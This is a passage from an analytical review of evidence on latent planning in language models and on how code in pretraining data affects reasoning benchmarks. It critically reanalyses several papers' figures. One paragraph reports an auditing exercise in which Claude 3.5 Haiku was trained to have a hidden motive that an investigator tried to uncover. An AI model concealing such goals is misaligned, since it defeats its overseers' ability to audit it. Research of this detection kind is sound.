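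Llama-3.1-70B has more parameters and layers than Gemma-3-27B, so greater size and depth were evidently not enough to produce a plan at the line break. Ma and Rui ask whether the difference comes from Gemma's architecture or its training, but their experiments cannot distinguish between the two. The replacement tests used only five pairs of lines, so the exact percentages are uncertain, though the gap between the models is very large.

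### Reading plans in a frontier model

There is less evidence from the most capable models, partly because outsiders cannot examine their activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6, when completing a couplet, internally represented "rabbit" as the rhyme before writing it.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the method in full in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses two extra copies of the model. One turns an activation into a written explanation, and the other tries to rebuild the original activation from that explanation alone. Training rewards explanations that allow an accurate reconstruction.

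This is still a form of decoding. The couplet example in the announcement shows what the activations contain but does not include a test of whether changing them would change the line. Anthropic also warns that the explanations can be wrong and sometimes mention details that are not in the text. However, the explanations do carry some information. In one exercise, Anthropic gave an automated investigator a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that it had trained to have a hidden motive. The investigator identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the explanations and in less than 3% without them.

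### Planning in games, code and formal tasks

The clearest evidence of planning in a formal domain comes from chess. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the transformer inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. It takes in a position and proposes a move in one pass, without trying out moves on a board. In certain positions, disturbing its activations at the squares of a good future move made it much worse at choosing the current move. Some attention heads carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones, and a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions with a single clear best line.

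So a transformer can learn to look ahead within a forward pass. But Leela's training differs greatly from a language model's. Its targets came from a search program that had already explored many moves ahead, so the network had to imitate the results of that search. Models trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello represent the current board, but *Before the Choice* notes that this differs from representing the boards that could follow.

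*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani et al., 2025) provides the most direct evidence on planning in code. The study looked for planned tokens in Gemma-2-2B as it wrote short Python programs. The model planned in some cases and improvised in others, even on similar problems and on successive tokens of the same program. It also improvised on the rhyming task for which Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned. Instruction tuning refined the planning already present rather than creating it. Writing code therefore does not reliably produce planning in a model of this size. The study cannot show whether pretraining on code helped, because it included no version of the model trained without code.

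Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, come closer to testing an effect of training data. They trained small transformers from scratch on two kinds of procedural data. The first was sequences generated by the rules of an artificial grammar. The second was networks of numbered points, each written as a shuffled list of connections, for which the model had to write a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal.

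To estimate how far ahead a model was preparing, they compressed its activations on the prompt into a short code A, and its final activations at each later output position into a code B. They then computed the mutual information between the two:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

This measure is zero when A and B are independent and grows as either reveals more about the other. It fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens on the grammar, but stayed fairly high over later steps on the paths. For short paths, the activations on the prompt held more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. The researchers suggest the model may be working backwards from the goal.

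Each path problem also had two correct solutions and a decoy. When the model gave one correct path, its activations on the prompt contained information about the other. They contained 7.6 times as much information about the unused solution as about the decoy for short paths, and 1.45 times as much for long paths.

Both datasets follow strict rules, but only one was associated with a long horizon, which counts against the idea that formal structure alone is enough to produce one. A model can often continue a grammar from nearby tokens, but it can't easily choose the first step of a path without considering where the path leads. If the same holds for real training data, code would encourage planning to the extent that predicting it requires looking ahead, and much code is routine. But the models were small, each was tested on the task it had learned, and nobody checked whether the longer horizon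 carried over to ordinary text. Like a probe, mutual information measures association, so the same objection applies. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues caution against treating it as a direct measure of planning.

### Does the training objective matter more than the data?

A rival account emphasizes how models learn. In ordinary pretraining, the network predicts each token from the true text before it, even if it would have written something different. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan examined the drawbacks of this method, called teacher forcing, in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024).

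Training rewards planning, but perhaps only weakly. Suppose a model fails to anticipate "accountant" and gives "an" a probability of only 20%. Its loss on that token is 1.6, compared with 0.1 if it had given 90%. The mistake adds no loss at later positions, because the training text supplies the correct "an" and the model can still predict "accountant". But when the model generates text itself, a wrong "a" remains in the context and can make the rest of the text worse.

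Bachmann and Nagarajan's main example is a graph with several arms extending from a central point. The model is given the connections and must write the path from the centre to a goal at the end of one arm. Only the first step is hard, since it requires tracing the right arm back from the goal. During training, the model is given the correct first step before it predicts the second, and from there it can look up each next connection. Models learned this shortcut and chose which arm to enter no better than chance. Writing the path in reverse, from the goal to the centre, made the problem easy.

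Source code presents similar situations. A program often imports a library at the top of the file and uses it much further down, so predicting the import means anticipating the rest of the program. But even if a model fails to predict the import, the import is in its context by the next line, and the model can use it to predict later calls to that library.

Hanna and Ameisen think teacher forcing may help explain why planning appears late. Backward planning is hard to learn because each kind of case needs its own mechanism, and a model may first exhaust simpler ways of lowering its loss. They suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs might create more pressure to plan, because the model then has to continue from its own mistakes. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally scored higher on planning than their base versions, but tuning changes both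 the data and the objective, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

One way to test the account is to keep the data fixed and change the objective. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did this by training some models to predict several upcoming tokens at once. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy rose from 60% to 85% on long paths and fell from 92% to 88% on short ones. They found no consistent difference in planning between the two objectives. In their experiments, the task affected the planning horizon much more than the objective did.

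Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) made a larger change in *Thinking into the Future*. Like COCONUT, their model feeds its final activations back in as input, and it does so several times before it outputs a token. It is trained to predict the next token at the first of these hidden steps, the token after that at the second, and so on. The hidden steps can also attend to each other, which lets the model revise its first prediction using later ones. In a Sudoku, for instance, two digits may fit the first empty cell until the model predicts that one of them must go in a later cell.

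The researchers trained two-layer transformers on the same puzzles in three ways. The "pause token" version adds blank tokens before the answer, which gives the model extra computation but no lookahead targets.

| Task | Ordinary training | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 4 × 4 | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| Sudoku, 9 × 9 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| ProsQA (finding connections in a graph) | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
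| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

The gains on Sudoku are large, but the gain on mazes is only about six out of 200 test mazes and could be chance. Some of the improvement comes from the extra passes through the network, because a version that repeated the passes without targets for the intermediate steps also beat ordinary training. But depth alone does not explain the improvement, because an ordinary transformer with 32 layers solved 80% of the small Sudokus, only slightly more than the two-layer one. The extra layers allowed longer chains of computation, but ordinary training on 1,800 puzzles did not teach the network to use them well.

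The method worked less well on existing language models. When Noci and colleagues applied it while fine-tuning Olmo 2 1B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B, results on mathematics and logic were mixed and overall about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. The models seemed to have trouble learning to look ahead during fine-tuning. The researchers suggest trying the method during pretraining.

The training objective can clearly matter, but these experiments do not show that it matters more than the data. Hanna and Ameisen found a hint that data matters when they compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-3. The base models were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", while the tuned models were much better at choosing between "is" and "are". Hanna and Ameisen attribute this mainly to the data, because the "a"/"an" task resembles ordinary pretraining text and the "is"/"are" task involves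 arithmetic, which instruction tuning emphasizes more. If they are right, models learn to plan in situations that appear often enough in their training data, and this ability does not automatically carry over to other situations.

None of these studies trained otherwise matched models on different shares of code or other formal data and then measured latent planning, so the evidence that training on code develops planning is indirect. The experiment looks feasible, since the steering method of Maar and colleagues works on models with 1 billion parameters and needs only 85 example lines for each rhyme family. It would be most informative if it tested the models on ordinary prose as well as code, because a model trained on more code might well anticipate the next few lines of a program better without being any better at preparing for the end of a sentence.

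## What adding or removing code does to reasoning scores

Several groups have trained models with different shares of code, but scored them on ordinary benchmarks rather than testing for latent planning. In these experiments, called ablations, researchers train otherwise matched models with and without one ingredient and compare the results. How to interpret the scores depends on what happens to the rest of the training data when code is added.

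### Replacing text with code, or adding code on top

Petty and colleagues ran the experiment both ways. They write the share of code as m, so a training set of N tokens has m × N tokens of code and (1 − m) × N tokens of web text. In the fixed-budget design, which they call competitive, N stays at 132 billion and m goes from 0 to 90%. In the additive design, the web text stays at 132 billion tokens and the code comes on top, so the total grows:

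N = 132 billion / (1 − m)

The additive design stops at 50% code because the total token count rises steeply with the share of code. A 90% share would have taken 1.32 trillion tokens, ten times the text-only amount. The table shows the calculations in billions of tokens.

| Code share | Fixed budget: text | Fixed budget: code | Additive: text | Additive: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 132 | 0 | 132 | 0 |
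| 25% | 99 | 33 | 132 | 44 |
| 50% | 66 | 66 | 132 | 132 |
| 90% | 13.2 | 118.8 | not run | not run |

With a fixed token budget, every token of code replaces a token of text. A higher score means the code helped more on that test than the text it replaced. A lower score is harder to interpret, because the code may have done harm or the model may have been trained on too little English. At 90% code, the model gets a tenth of the text that a text-only model would, and may not be able to process the question. Fixed-budget experiments also differ from the choice developers usually face, since a developer who wants more code can add it without removing text.

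The additive design keeps the amount of text fixed but lengthens training. At 50% code, a model trains for two million steps instead of one million, and more training usually helps whatever the data. Comparing this model with the original, trained on 132 billion tokens of text, shows only whether adding code is better than adding nothing. Petty and colleagues therefore also trained text-only models of the same total length. The model trained on 132 billion tokens of text and 132 billion of code can then be compared with one trained on 264 billion tokens of text. This is another fixed-budget comparison, with a larger budget, and it shows whether adding code is better than adding more text.

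### Gains on formal output and arithmetic, losses on language and facts

Petty and colleagues trained five 374-million-parameter models on each mixture, each from a different random starting point. They then fitted a straight line to the scores for each task. The slope is the predicted change in accuracy from no code to all code.

They first tested compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts, after briefly fine-tuning on each task. In COGS and its simpler variant COGS-vf, the model turns a sentence into a logical formula. For example, "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" becomes `eat(agent = hedgehog, theme = *cake(nmod.on = *bed))`. Some test sentences put a known word in a new role, such as "hedgehog" as the subject when the model had seen it only as an object. Others put a known structure in a new place, such as attaching a phrase like "on the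 mat" to the subject. In English Passivization, the model rewrites an active sentence as a passive one, so the output is ordinary English.

The slopes below are in percentage points. The last column is for the text-only models with the same total length as the additive ones.

| Task | Fixed budget | Additive | More text instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| COGS, new word roles | +2.2 | +3.0 | +2.4 |
| COGS, new structures | +0.9 | +0.7 | 0.0 |
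| COGS-vf, new word roles | +1.4 | +2.5 | +2.4 |
| COGS-vf, new structures | +14.7 | +16.5 | −4.8 |
| English Passivization | −41.6 | −26.3 | −19.3 |

On new word roles, extra text helped almost as much as extra code, so most of the additive gain probably came from longer training. On new structures in COGS-vf, however, code helped and extra text did not. The additive models had at most 50% code, so the change over that range is about half the slope, or 8 points on a starting accuracy of about 16%. On the harder COGS version, accuracy stayed near zero for every mixture.

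Petty and colleagues tested whether code, which has strict syntax, helped only by teaching models to write well-formed formulas. They counted how often the parentheses in the models' formulas balanced. More code generally made little difference, which suggests that the models got better at working out who did what to whom. However, balanced parentheses are a crude measure of whether a formula is well formed.

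Accuracy also improved on multiple-choice arithmetic questions with numbers of one to five digits. With a fixed budget, the slope was 6 points for one-digit problems and 12 to 14 points for three digits or more. Accuracy peaked at 40% to 50% code and then tended to fall. In the additive design the slopes were steeper, from 17 points for one digit to 40 for five, which corresponds to a rise in five-digit accuracy from about 19% to 39% over the range tested. The published arithmetic results include no text-only models trained for the same length, so extra training may explain some of the additive gain, but it cannot explain the fixed-budget gain.

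Scores fell on several tasks that depend on language or facts. On general knowledge questions, such as how many legs a horse has, the slope was −8.4 points with a fixed budget and −9.7 in the additive design. For finding the shared meaning in words like "pyre" and "antipyretic", the slopes were −9.3 and −4.9. Scores on Fantasy Reasoning, which asks what follows from the rules of an imaginary situation, fell by 4.7 and 6.2 points. The paper also lists a task on implied meaning among those that code harms, but its scores barely changed, with slopes of −1.3 and +0.6. The additive losses can't come from a shortage of text. Petty and colleagues suggest that a smaller relative share of language weakens what models learn about how language works.

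The paper measured code's overall effect on BigBench, a collection of 204 varied tasks, by comparing the real slopes with slopes from shuffled data, leaving out tasks about programming. On multiple-choice tasks with a fixed budget, code made the slopes significantly more varied (p = 0.0002) and raised the upper quartile (p = 0.006), with clear gains on the tasks that benefited most. The average slope did not differ significantly from chance, so this result is weaker than the paper's summary, which says that code tends to improve performance in aggregate.

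It is hard to tell how well the lines fit because the paper's R² values appear to be wrong. R² should be the fraction of variation that a line explains, so a flat line should get 0, but the paper gives one 1.000. If the published values are actually 1 − R², the line for fixed-budget arithmetic scores explains only about a tenth of their variation, which would be plausible if the scores rise and then fall as the share of code increases.

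### The order of code and text

Aryabumi and colleagues trained 64 models with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. Their comparisons all use a fixed budget. To get text without code, they took a large web collection and removed everything from GitHub and Stack Exchange, which left 503 billion tokens. Their main experiment compares four recipes of 400 billion tokens each:

- **Text-only:** no code at all.
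- **Balanced-only:** half code and half text throughout.
- **Balanced-then-text:** 200 billion tokens of the balanced mixture, then 200 billion that are 90% text and 10% code.
- **Code-then-text:** 200 billion tokens of code, a fifth of it markup such as HTML, then the same mostly-text mixture.

The reasoning score is average accuracy on 11 benchmarks, and the knowledge score is the average on two sets of factual questions. These results are for the smaller models, before any cooldown.

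| Recipe | Text (billions) | Code (billions) | Reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only | 400 | 0 | 49.0 | 9.5 |
| Balanced-only | 200 | 200 | 51.8 | 8.1 |
| Balanced-then-text | 280 | 120 | 53.0 | 9.9 |
| Code-then-text | 180 | 220 | 53.3 | 9.5 |

Aryabumi and colleagues report relative gains in reasoning over text-only of 3.2% for balanced-only, 8.2% for balanced-then-text and 8.8% for code-then-text. The last two match the table and amount to about 4 percentage points each. The 3.2% does not match, because the table's scores of 49.0 for text-only and 51.8 for balanced-only give a gain of 5.7%. The paper's comparisons between balanced-only and the other two code recipes are consistent with the 51.8, so the 3.2% is probably the mistake.

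Code-then-text scored higher than the text-only model even though it was trained on less than half as much text. But some of its lead comes from the order of the training data. Balanced-only was trained on a similar amount of code, but code-then-text, which ended on text, scored 1.5 points higher. Ending on material that resembles the test questions seems to help. Aryabumi and colleagues report one score per recipe, without repeated runs from different random starts, so it is unclear how much these scores vary by chance.

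Another language model, Cohere's Command-R+, also compared the models' answers to 200 open-ended prompts that did not involve code. Code-then-text and balanced-only each won about 13 more comparisons against text-only than they lost, a margin of 6.6 percentage points.

The 2.8-billion-parameter models scored only 5% to 9% higher on reasoning than the small models, while their knowledge scores were nearly three times as high. Balanced-then-text and code-then-text still beat balanced-only on natural-language tasks, by 6.1% and 6.9%. All the comparisons reported at this size are between recipes that include code, so they support finishing on text but do not show how much performance a larger model loses when trained without code.

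### The amount and quality of code

In another experiment, Aryabumi and colleagues varied only the share of code, training six small models from scratch for 200 billion tokens each with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100% code. Reasoning scores were highest at 25% code, where they were 3.4% higher than with no code, or less than two percentage points. Scores held up until 75% code and then fell quickly, to 18.3% below the text-only model at 100%. The model with 75% code was trained on only 50 billion tokens of text, so for these benchmarks code could replace the other 150 billion.

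Factual knowledge fell much more than reasoning as the share of code rose. It was down 3.4% at 25% code, 31% at 75%, and 86% at 100%. Performance on programming tests improved steadily as code increased. A developer choosing a mixture therefore gives up factual knowledge to gain programming ability, while reasoning changes little over a wide range of mixtures.

The kind of code also mattered. Aryabumi and colleagues started from a model trained only on code from the web, then replaced part of the data while keeping the total at 200 billion tokens.

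| Replacement | Share replaced | Reasoning | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markup languages | 20% | +2.8% | −15.7% |
| GitHub, Stack Exchange and notebook data | 15% | +6.3% | −9.4% |
| Synthetic Python problems | 10% | +9.0% | +44.9% |

The synthetic set was a proprietary collection of formally verified programming problems. It had 3.2 billion tokens, so filling 10% of the budget took about six passes over it. The 9% gain is large for so little data, but the baseline was a weak model trained only on code, which hurts reasoning scores. In the balanced-then-text recipe, the same data improved reasoning by only about 2%. The synthetic set had a further advantage on the programming tests because they used Python.

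Two of the three replacements contain more natural language than ordinary source files, and both improved reasoning but made programming worse. Some of the reasoning gains credited to code may come from explanations in natural language. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) finds that pure code alone does not directly improve reasoning.

### What a short cooldown changes

Aryabumi and colleagues also gave all four recipes a cooldown of 40 billion tokens, a tenth of the main run. The cooldown data was 20% code, and the rest was high-quality text, mathematics and instructions.

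| Recipe | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only | 49.0 | 54.1 |
| Balanced-only | 51.8 | 53.2 |
| Balanced-then-text | 53.0 | 54.9 |
| Code-then-text | 53.3 | 52.1 |

The cooldown improved the text-only model more than any amount of earlier code had. That model overtook two of the three code recipes, and balanced-then-text's lead over it shrank from 4.0 points to 0.8. Code-then-text went from the best of the four to the worst.

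The text-only model's cooldown included 8 billion tokens of code, so this result doesn't mean that code is useless. A small amount of code near the end of training may help as much as a much larger amount earlier. Aryabumi and colleagues tested this in part by giving the balanced-then-text model a cooldown with and without code. With code, reasoning rose by 3.6%, knowledge by 10.1% and programming by 20%. Without code, knowledge rose by 3.1%, but reasoning and programming did not improve. The judge model rated the answers after cooldown better than those before it in 52.3% of comparisons when the cooldown included code, and in 48.2% when it didn't.

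However, that model had already seen 120 billion tokens of code. A text-only model with a code-free cooldown would be the most informative case, but the summary of recipes gives no reasoning score for one. Without that score, the headline 8% figure is best read as the effect of code on a model that has not finished training. Leaving code out of the main run could have little lasting effect on these scores if code is added later.

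### Earlier comparisons

*At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* is often cited as early experimental evidence. It compares a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on Chinese text and Python with text-only models of 2.6 and 13 billion parameters built by another team. The model with code also had more training data, a fresh sample of text, and a tokenizer with a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens instead of 40,000.

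The differences in score are small. Accuracy with and without code was 46.06% and 45.93% on science questions, 28.7% and 27.0% on legal questions, and 36.1% and 32.2% on analogies. In logic, the code model scored 40.9%, the small text model 36.4% and the large text model 45.5%. Those percentages correspond to 9, 8 and 10 correct answers out of 22, so the code model's apparent gain over the small text model may be a single question. The large model's higher logic score also contradicts the paper's statement that the code model outdid it in these reasoning scenarios.

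The paper also reports a gain with chain of thought, but the researchers put the reasoning into the prompt, so the models only had to read it. Both models improved greatly with this help, and on analogies the text-only model gained slightly more, 37.3 points against 36.7.

Petty and colleagues also describe a study by Shayne Longpre and others in which removing code hurt question answering in several subject areas. That study did not hold the amount of data constant, so the lower scores might come from training on less data overall.

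Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of code while building *Dolma*, an open collection of three trillion tokens. They trained three models on data with 0%, 5% and 15% code, using their standard set-up of about 1 billion parameters and up to 150 billion tokens. The model trained without code failed bAbI, a set of questions about short stories, while the other two had some success. All three failed the school mathematics problems in GSM8K when they had to answer in the ordinary way, so that result can't show whether code helped. The researchers warn that their results, which come from small models and limited tasks, may not predict what happens in larger models.

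### Writing a program instead of an answer

The three *Dolma* models did better on GSM8K when they could write a program and have a computer run it, scoring 11.8%, 14.2% and 14.7% in order of increasing code in their pretraining data. Most of the improvement came from using programs, since even the model with no code in its pretraining mixture went from failure to 11.8%. That model must have learned enough programming from later training or from stray code in its web text. Pretraining on code added another two to three points, but only when the models solved problems by writing programs.

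The method comes from *PAL* (2022). For a problem about a boy who has five toys and gets two from each parent, the model writes a few lines of Python that add the numbers, and an interpreter runs them. The model still has to understand the problem and choose the right operations, but it no longer has to do the arithmetic or keep track of intermediate results.

The prompting method can greatly change how far one model outscores another. *PAL* compares program-aided prompting, in which the model writes code and an interpreter runs it, with ordinary written reasoning in three OpenAI models.

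| Method | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 26.5 | 46.9 | 65.3 |
| Program | 8.6 | 65.8 | 69.8 |

From the first model to the second, the score rises by 20 points with written reasoning and by 57 with programs. These models differ in many ways besides code, so neither figure measures the effect of code data. But a researcher who tested only with programs would report almost three times the improvement found with written reasoning.

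A program is also written reasoning, so a model that gets better at writing programs has not necessarily become any better at unwritten reasoning.

Petty and colleagues tested compositional tasks that fall somewhere between programming and ordinary language. Turning a sentence into a formula and turning it into the passive both require the model to identify the sentence's parts and rearrange them. Adding code to pretraining improved performance when the output was a formula but reduced it when the output was English. This suggests that code did not teach a general skill of combining parts, which should have improved both.

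Aryabumi and colleagues exclude programming tests from their reasoning average, so program-writing scores cannot account for those gains. It is less clear what the average measures.

### How much reasoning the benchmarks require

The 11 benchmarks mostly consist of short questions that have a few possible answers and rarely need more than one judgment. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage. In StoryCloze and HellaSwag, the model picks how a story or description continues, and in COPA it picks the more likely cause or effect of an event. SocialIQA covers how people behave and feel. In WinoGrande, the model picks which of two things a sentence refers to. SciQ and ARC-Easy contain school science questions. The rest cover reading comprehension and judging whether one statement follows from another.

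Some benchmarks are also very small. The public validation set for CB, one of the reading tests, has 56 questions, and each benchmark counts equally in the average. If Aryabumi and colleagues used that set, as is common, ten more correct answers on CB would raise the overall reasoning score by 1.6 points, twice the lead that balanced-then-text had after cooldown.

An average can also hide opposite effects. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) examines nine training mixtures with 25%, 35% or 45% code. In models with 1 billion parameters, HellaSwag scores fell as the share of code rose, with a correlation of −0.94, while SocialIQA and BoolQ scores tended to rise, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.35. With only nine mixtures, these two weaker correlations could easily be due to chance, but the HellaSwag correlation is much less likely to be. All three benchmarks are in the suite of 11, so a higher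 average doesn't necessarily mean that reasoning improved overall.

The other tests in these studies vary in how many steps they take and whether the model writes them down.

| Test | What a correct answer takes | Are the steps written out? |
|---|---|---|
| Suite of 11 benchmarks | Usually one judgment about a text or situation | No |
| COGS-vf | Finding the role of each part of a sentence | Partly, because the formula sets out the structure |
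| Multi-digit arithmetic | Several operations, or ruling out the other options | No |
| GSM8K | Several calculations in order | Usually |
| GSM8K with programs | Choosing the calculations | Yes, as code |
| bAbI | Combining up to three facts from a story | No |

Arithmetic takes several operations that the model doesn't write out, but the last digit can rule out most of the options, as with 697 times 205. Another question asks for the product of 68,824 and 42,716 and gives seven options, two of which are the words "banana" and "house". Only two of the five numbers end in 4, as the product must, and a rough estimate is enough to choose between them.

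Aryabumi and colleagues tested their small models on GSM8K after cooldown. A model trained without code scored 2.9%, and one trained with code at every stage scored 4.12%. The relative gain is 42%, but it amounts to about 54 correct answers out of 1,319 instead of 38. Both scores are too low to show much about how code affects longer reasoning.

The largest change on a test with dependent steps comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023). The researchers replaced increasing amounts of web text with Python in the training data of 4.2-billion-parameter models, and trained each mixture from five random starts. In the test, bAbI, a story might say that Mary picked up the milk and then went to the garden, and the model must work out where the milk is. Models trained without Python scored 0.0. The score rose to 12.5 with the smallest share of Python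 and levelled off at 23 to 25 once Python made up half the data. Scores on WinoGrande, adjusted for guessing, fell from 17.0 with no Python to 5.3 with the most.

Here the steps depend on each other, the model does not write them down, and the gain is much larger than the variation between runs. But the chains are only two or three steps long. The text-only models' score of zero is also suspicious, because a model that guessed among the places in the story would sometimes be right. They may have failed to answer in the expected form, in which case some of the gain comes from learning the format. Scores also varied between runs by about 7 points either way with small shares of Python, compared with about 1 point when half the data was Python. The model may have learned the ability in some runs but not in others.

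## Which part of code data carries the benefit

Much of the code in these ablations came with explanatory text. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, a 2026 paper by Yuze Zhao and colleagues, tries to separate the effect of the programs from that of the text by comparing models pretrained with and without standalone programs.

### Removing programs but keeping explanations

The researchers assembled about 10 trillion tokens and sorted them into seven domains: web text, pure code, code-text data, mathematics, Wikipedia, books and multilingual text. The pure code came mainly from GitHub. They removed comments and boilerplate from it and required that code make up more than 60% of what was left. Notebooks, question-and-answer pages and pieces of web markup went into the code-text domain.

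Zhao and colleagues' main models are mixtures of experts, in which the second step of a layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. They trained one model on everything, one without pure code and one without mathematics. They kept the token budget the same by sampling more from the remaining domains in proportion. All three models were trained on the code-text data.

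The model trained with pure code was much better at programming than the one trained without it, but worse at mathematics. It scored 14.38% lower on average across the mathematics benchmarks. It did 0.4% better on GSM8K, but 22.64% worse on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 47.16% worse on the harder OlympiadBench. It also scored about 2% lower on two commonsense tests, PIQA and HellaSwag.

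Including mathematics data raised scores on two tests of competitive programming, CodeForces by 37.11% and LiveCodeBench by 11.26%. But it lowered scores by 17.30% on CruxEval, which tests whether a model can work out what short Python functions do, and by 6.12% on MBPP, a set of basic programming tasks. The researchers conclude that domains compete for a fixed budget.

### The effects in absolute terms

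All these percentages are relative, so a fall from two correct answers to one would count as a 50% drop. The paper's appendix gives absolute scores only for four smaller models. One has 32 experts per layer instead of 64, one has 16, and the other two are dense models, which have no separate experts. Each cell below gives the score with pure code, then the score without it.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva-Math |
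|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 experts | 54.6 / 56.5 | 26.4 / 33.6 | 10.2 / 9.3 | 9.9 / 13.6 |
| 16 experts | 46.4 / 49.7 | 24.0 / 27.0 | 14.2 / 10.8 | 9.9 / 13.2 |
| Dense, 5 billion parameters | 64.6 / 63.1 | 38.0 / 45.4 | 15.6 / 12.9 | 18.0 / 14.3 |
| Dense, 1 billion parameters | 27.0 / 29.6 | 22.8 / 25.6 | 4.2 / 0.6 | 7.4 / 7.0 |

The results on MATH500, a sample of 500 problems from MATH, support the main result, since all four models did worse with pure code, by about 3 to 7 points. But all four did better with it on OlympiadBench, the opposite of the reported 47% fall. Minerva-Math had the largest fall in the main experiment, 71.53%, but here two models did better with pure code and two did worse. That test has only 272 problems, and no model's score changed by more than ten answers.

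Averaged over all the mathematics tests listed for each model, scores are 0.9 to 2.1 points higher when pure code is left out, a relative difference of 3% to 6%. The direction is consistent, but the effect is much smaller than 14%.

The mathematics ablation is weaker evidence. With mathematics data, all four smaller models scored higher on CruxEval and three of the four scored lower on LiveCodeBench, so both effects are mostly the opposite of the main result. Zhao and colleagues write that the smaller models show the same qualitative pattern, which is true of MATH but not of these two tests. The table also contains errors. In four of its five categories, the 32-expert and 16-expert models have identical overall scores although their individual scores differ.

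### What took the place of the code

When code was removed, the other domains, including mathematics, were scaled up to replace it. If code makes up a share c of the mixture, removing it multiplies every other domain by 1 / (1 − c). Code usually makes up 10% to 30% of the mixture, according to the paper, so the model without code would get 11% to 43% more mathematics and code-text data. The appendix notes that spending tokens on code leaves fewer for mathematics and lowers mathematics scores. Replacing the code with web text alone would have kept the amounts of mathematics and code-text data the same.

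*DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes an experiment that kept the amount of mathematics fixed. The researchers trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens of mathematics and gave some of them another 400 billion tokens of code or general text. They scored the models on written reasoning.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 20.5% | 13.1% |
| General text, then mathematics | 19.1% | 14.4% |
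| Code, then mathematics | 21.9% | 15.3% |
| Code and mathematics mixed | 17.6% | 12.1% |

Mixing in code lowered both scores even though the model saw just as much mathematics, so a shortage of mathematics tokens may not fully explain Zhao and colleagues' result. But code helped when the model trained on it first. The differences are only one to three points, but they suggest that training order matters about as much as including code.

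The training recipe published by Zhao and colleagues keeps the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, with no cooldown. In experiments by Aryabumi and colleagues, a cooldown removed most of the differences between recipes. Zhao and colleagues' recipe also specifies 24,000 steps of 2,048 sequences, about 49 million sequences in total. Covering 10 trillion tokens would require sequences of about 200,000 tokens each, so 10 trillion is probably the size of the collection, and the models trained on a small part of it.

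### Mathematics laid out like code

Zhao and colleagues then looked for data that would help with hard mathematics. They trained a simple text classifier on 200,000 samples each of code and other text, and used it to find mathematics documents that resemble code in form. They call these documents cognitive scaffolds.

Their example is to find the integers n for which n² + n + 1 divides n⁵ + n² + 1. The solution, written in labelled steps, replaces n⁵ with n² because n³ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n² + n + 1. The problem then reduces to whether n² + n + 1 divides 2n + 1.

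The scaffolds replaced other mathematics documents, so the amount of mathematics data stayed the same. Mathematics scores rose by 17.56% on average, and programming scores fell by about 1%. The table compares this with the effect of pure code.

| Test | Including pure code | Including scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +0.4% | −6.29% |
| CMath | −3% | −2.00% |
| MathBench | −10.23% | +14.51% |
| College Math | −12.48% | +30.05% |
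| MATH | −22.64% | +23.17% |
| OlympiadBench | −47.16% | +47.78% |

This experiment is better controlled than the code ablation because neither model gets extra mathematics. It suggests that the form of mathematical text matters, at least for harder problems. It doesn't show which feature of the form is responsible, because the selected documents differ from the original mathematics data in several ways. They are five times as long, have 4.4 derivation steps on average instead of 3.4, and contain far more indentation. A comparison with equally long documents in ordinary prose would have helped. The classifier's 97% accuracy is also less relevant than it looks, because it measures how well the classifier recognises code rather than good reasoning.

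For MATH and OlympiadBench, the values in the two columns are nearly equal in size but opposite in sign. If both comparisons used the same baseline model, an unusually low score for that model would produce this pattern. The paper reports no repeated runs that could rule this out, and no absolute scores for the scaffold experiment.

### What expert routing can show

Zhao and colleagues also examined which experts their models used while answering questions on mathematics, programming and general knowledge. They compared models with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the shares of tokens that two models send to each expert, and M is the average of P and Q, then

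JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ p log(p / m) + ½ Σ q log(q / m)

The result is zero when both models use their experts in the same proportions. Removing pure code considerably changed the routing of programming questions, and removing mathematics changed the routing of mathematics questions. Removing the scaffolds had smaller, more diffuse effects. The researchers present this as evidence about the mechanism and suggest that scaffolds improve reasoning without disturbing how the model divides work among its experts.

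Routing differences show that training data affected something inside the model, but their link to reasoning is weak. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) point out that a router is a linear function of a token's activations, so tokens with similar activations go to similar experts. Routing therefore reflects how a model represents text, including its style. When they compared written solutions to competition problems, two different models' solutions to the same problem shared about 60% of their most-used experts, no more than one model's solutions to different problems did. In the data ablations, each model wrote its own answers, so some of the divergence in routing may come from wording.

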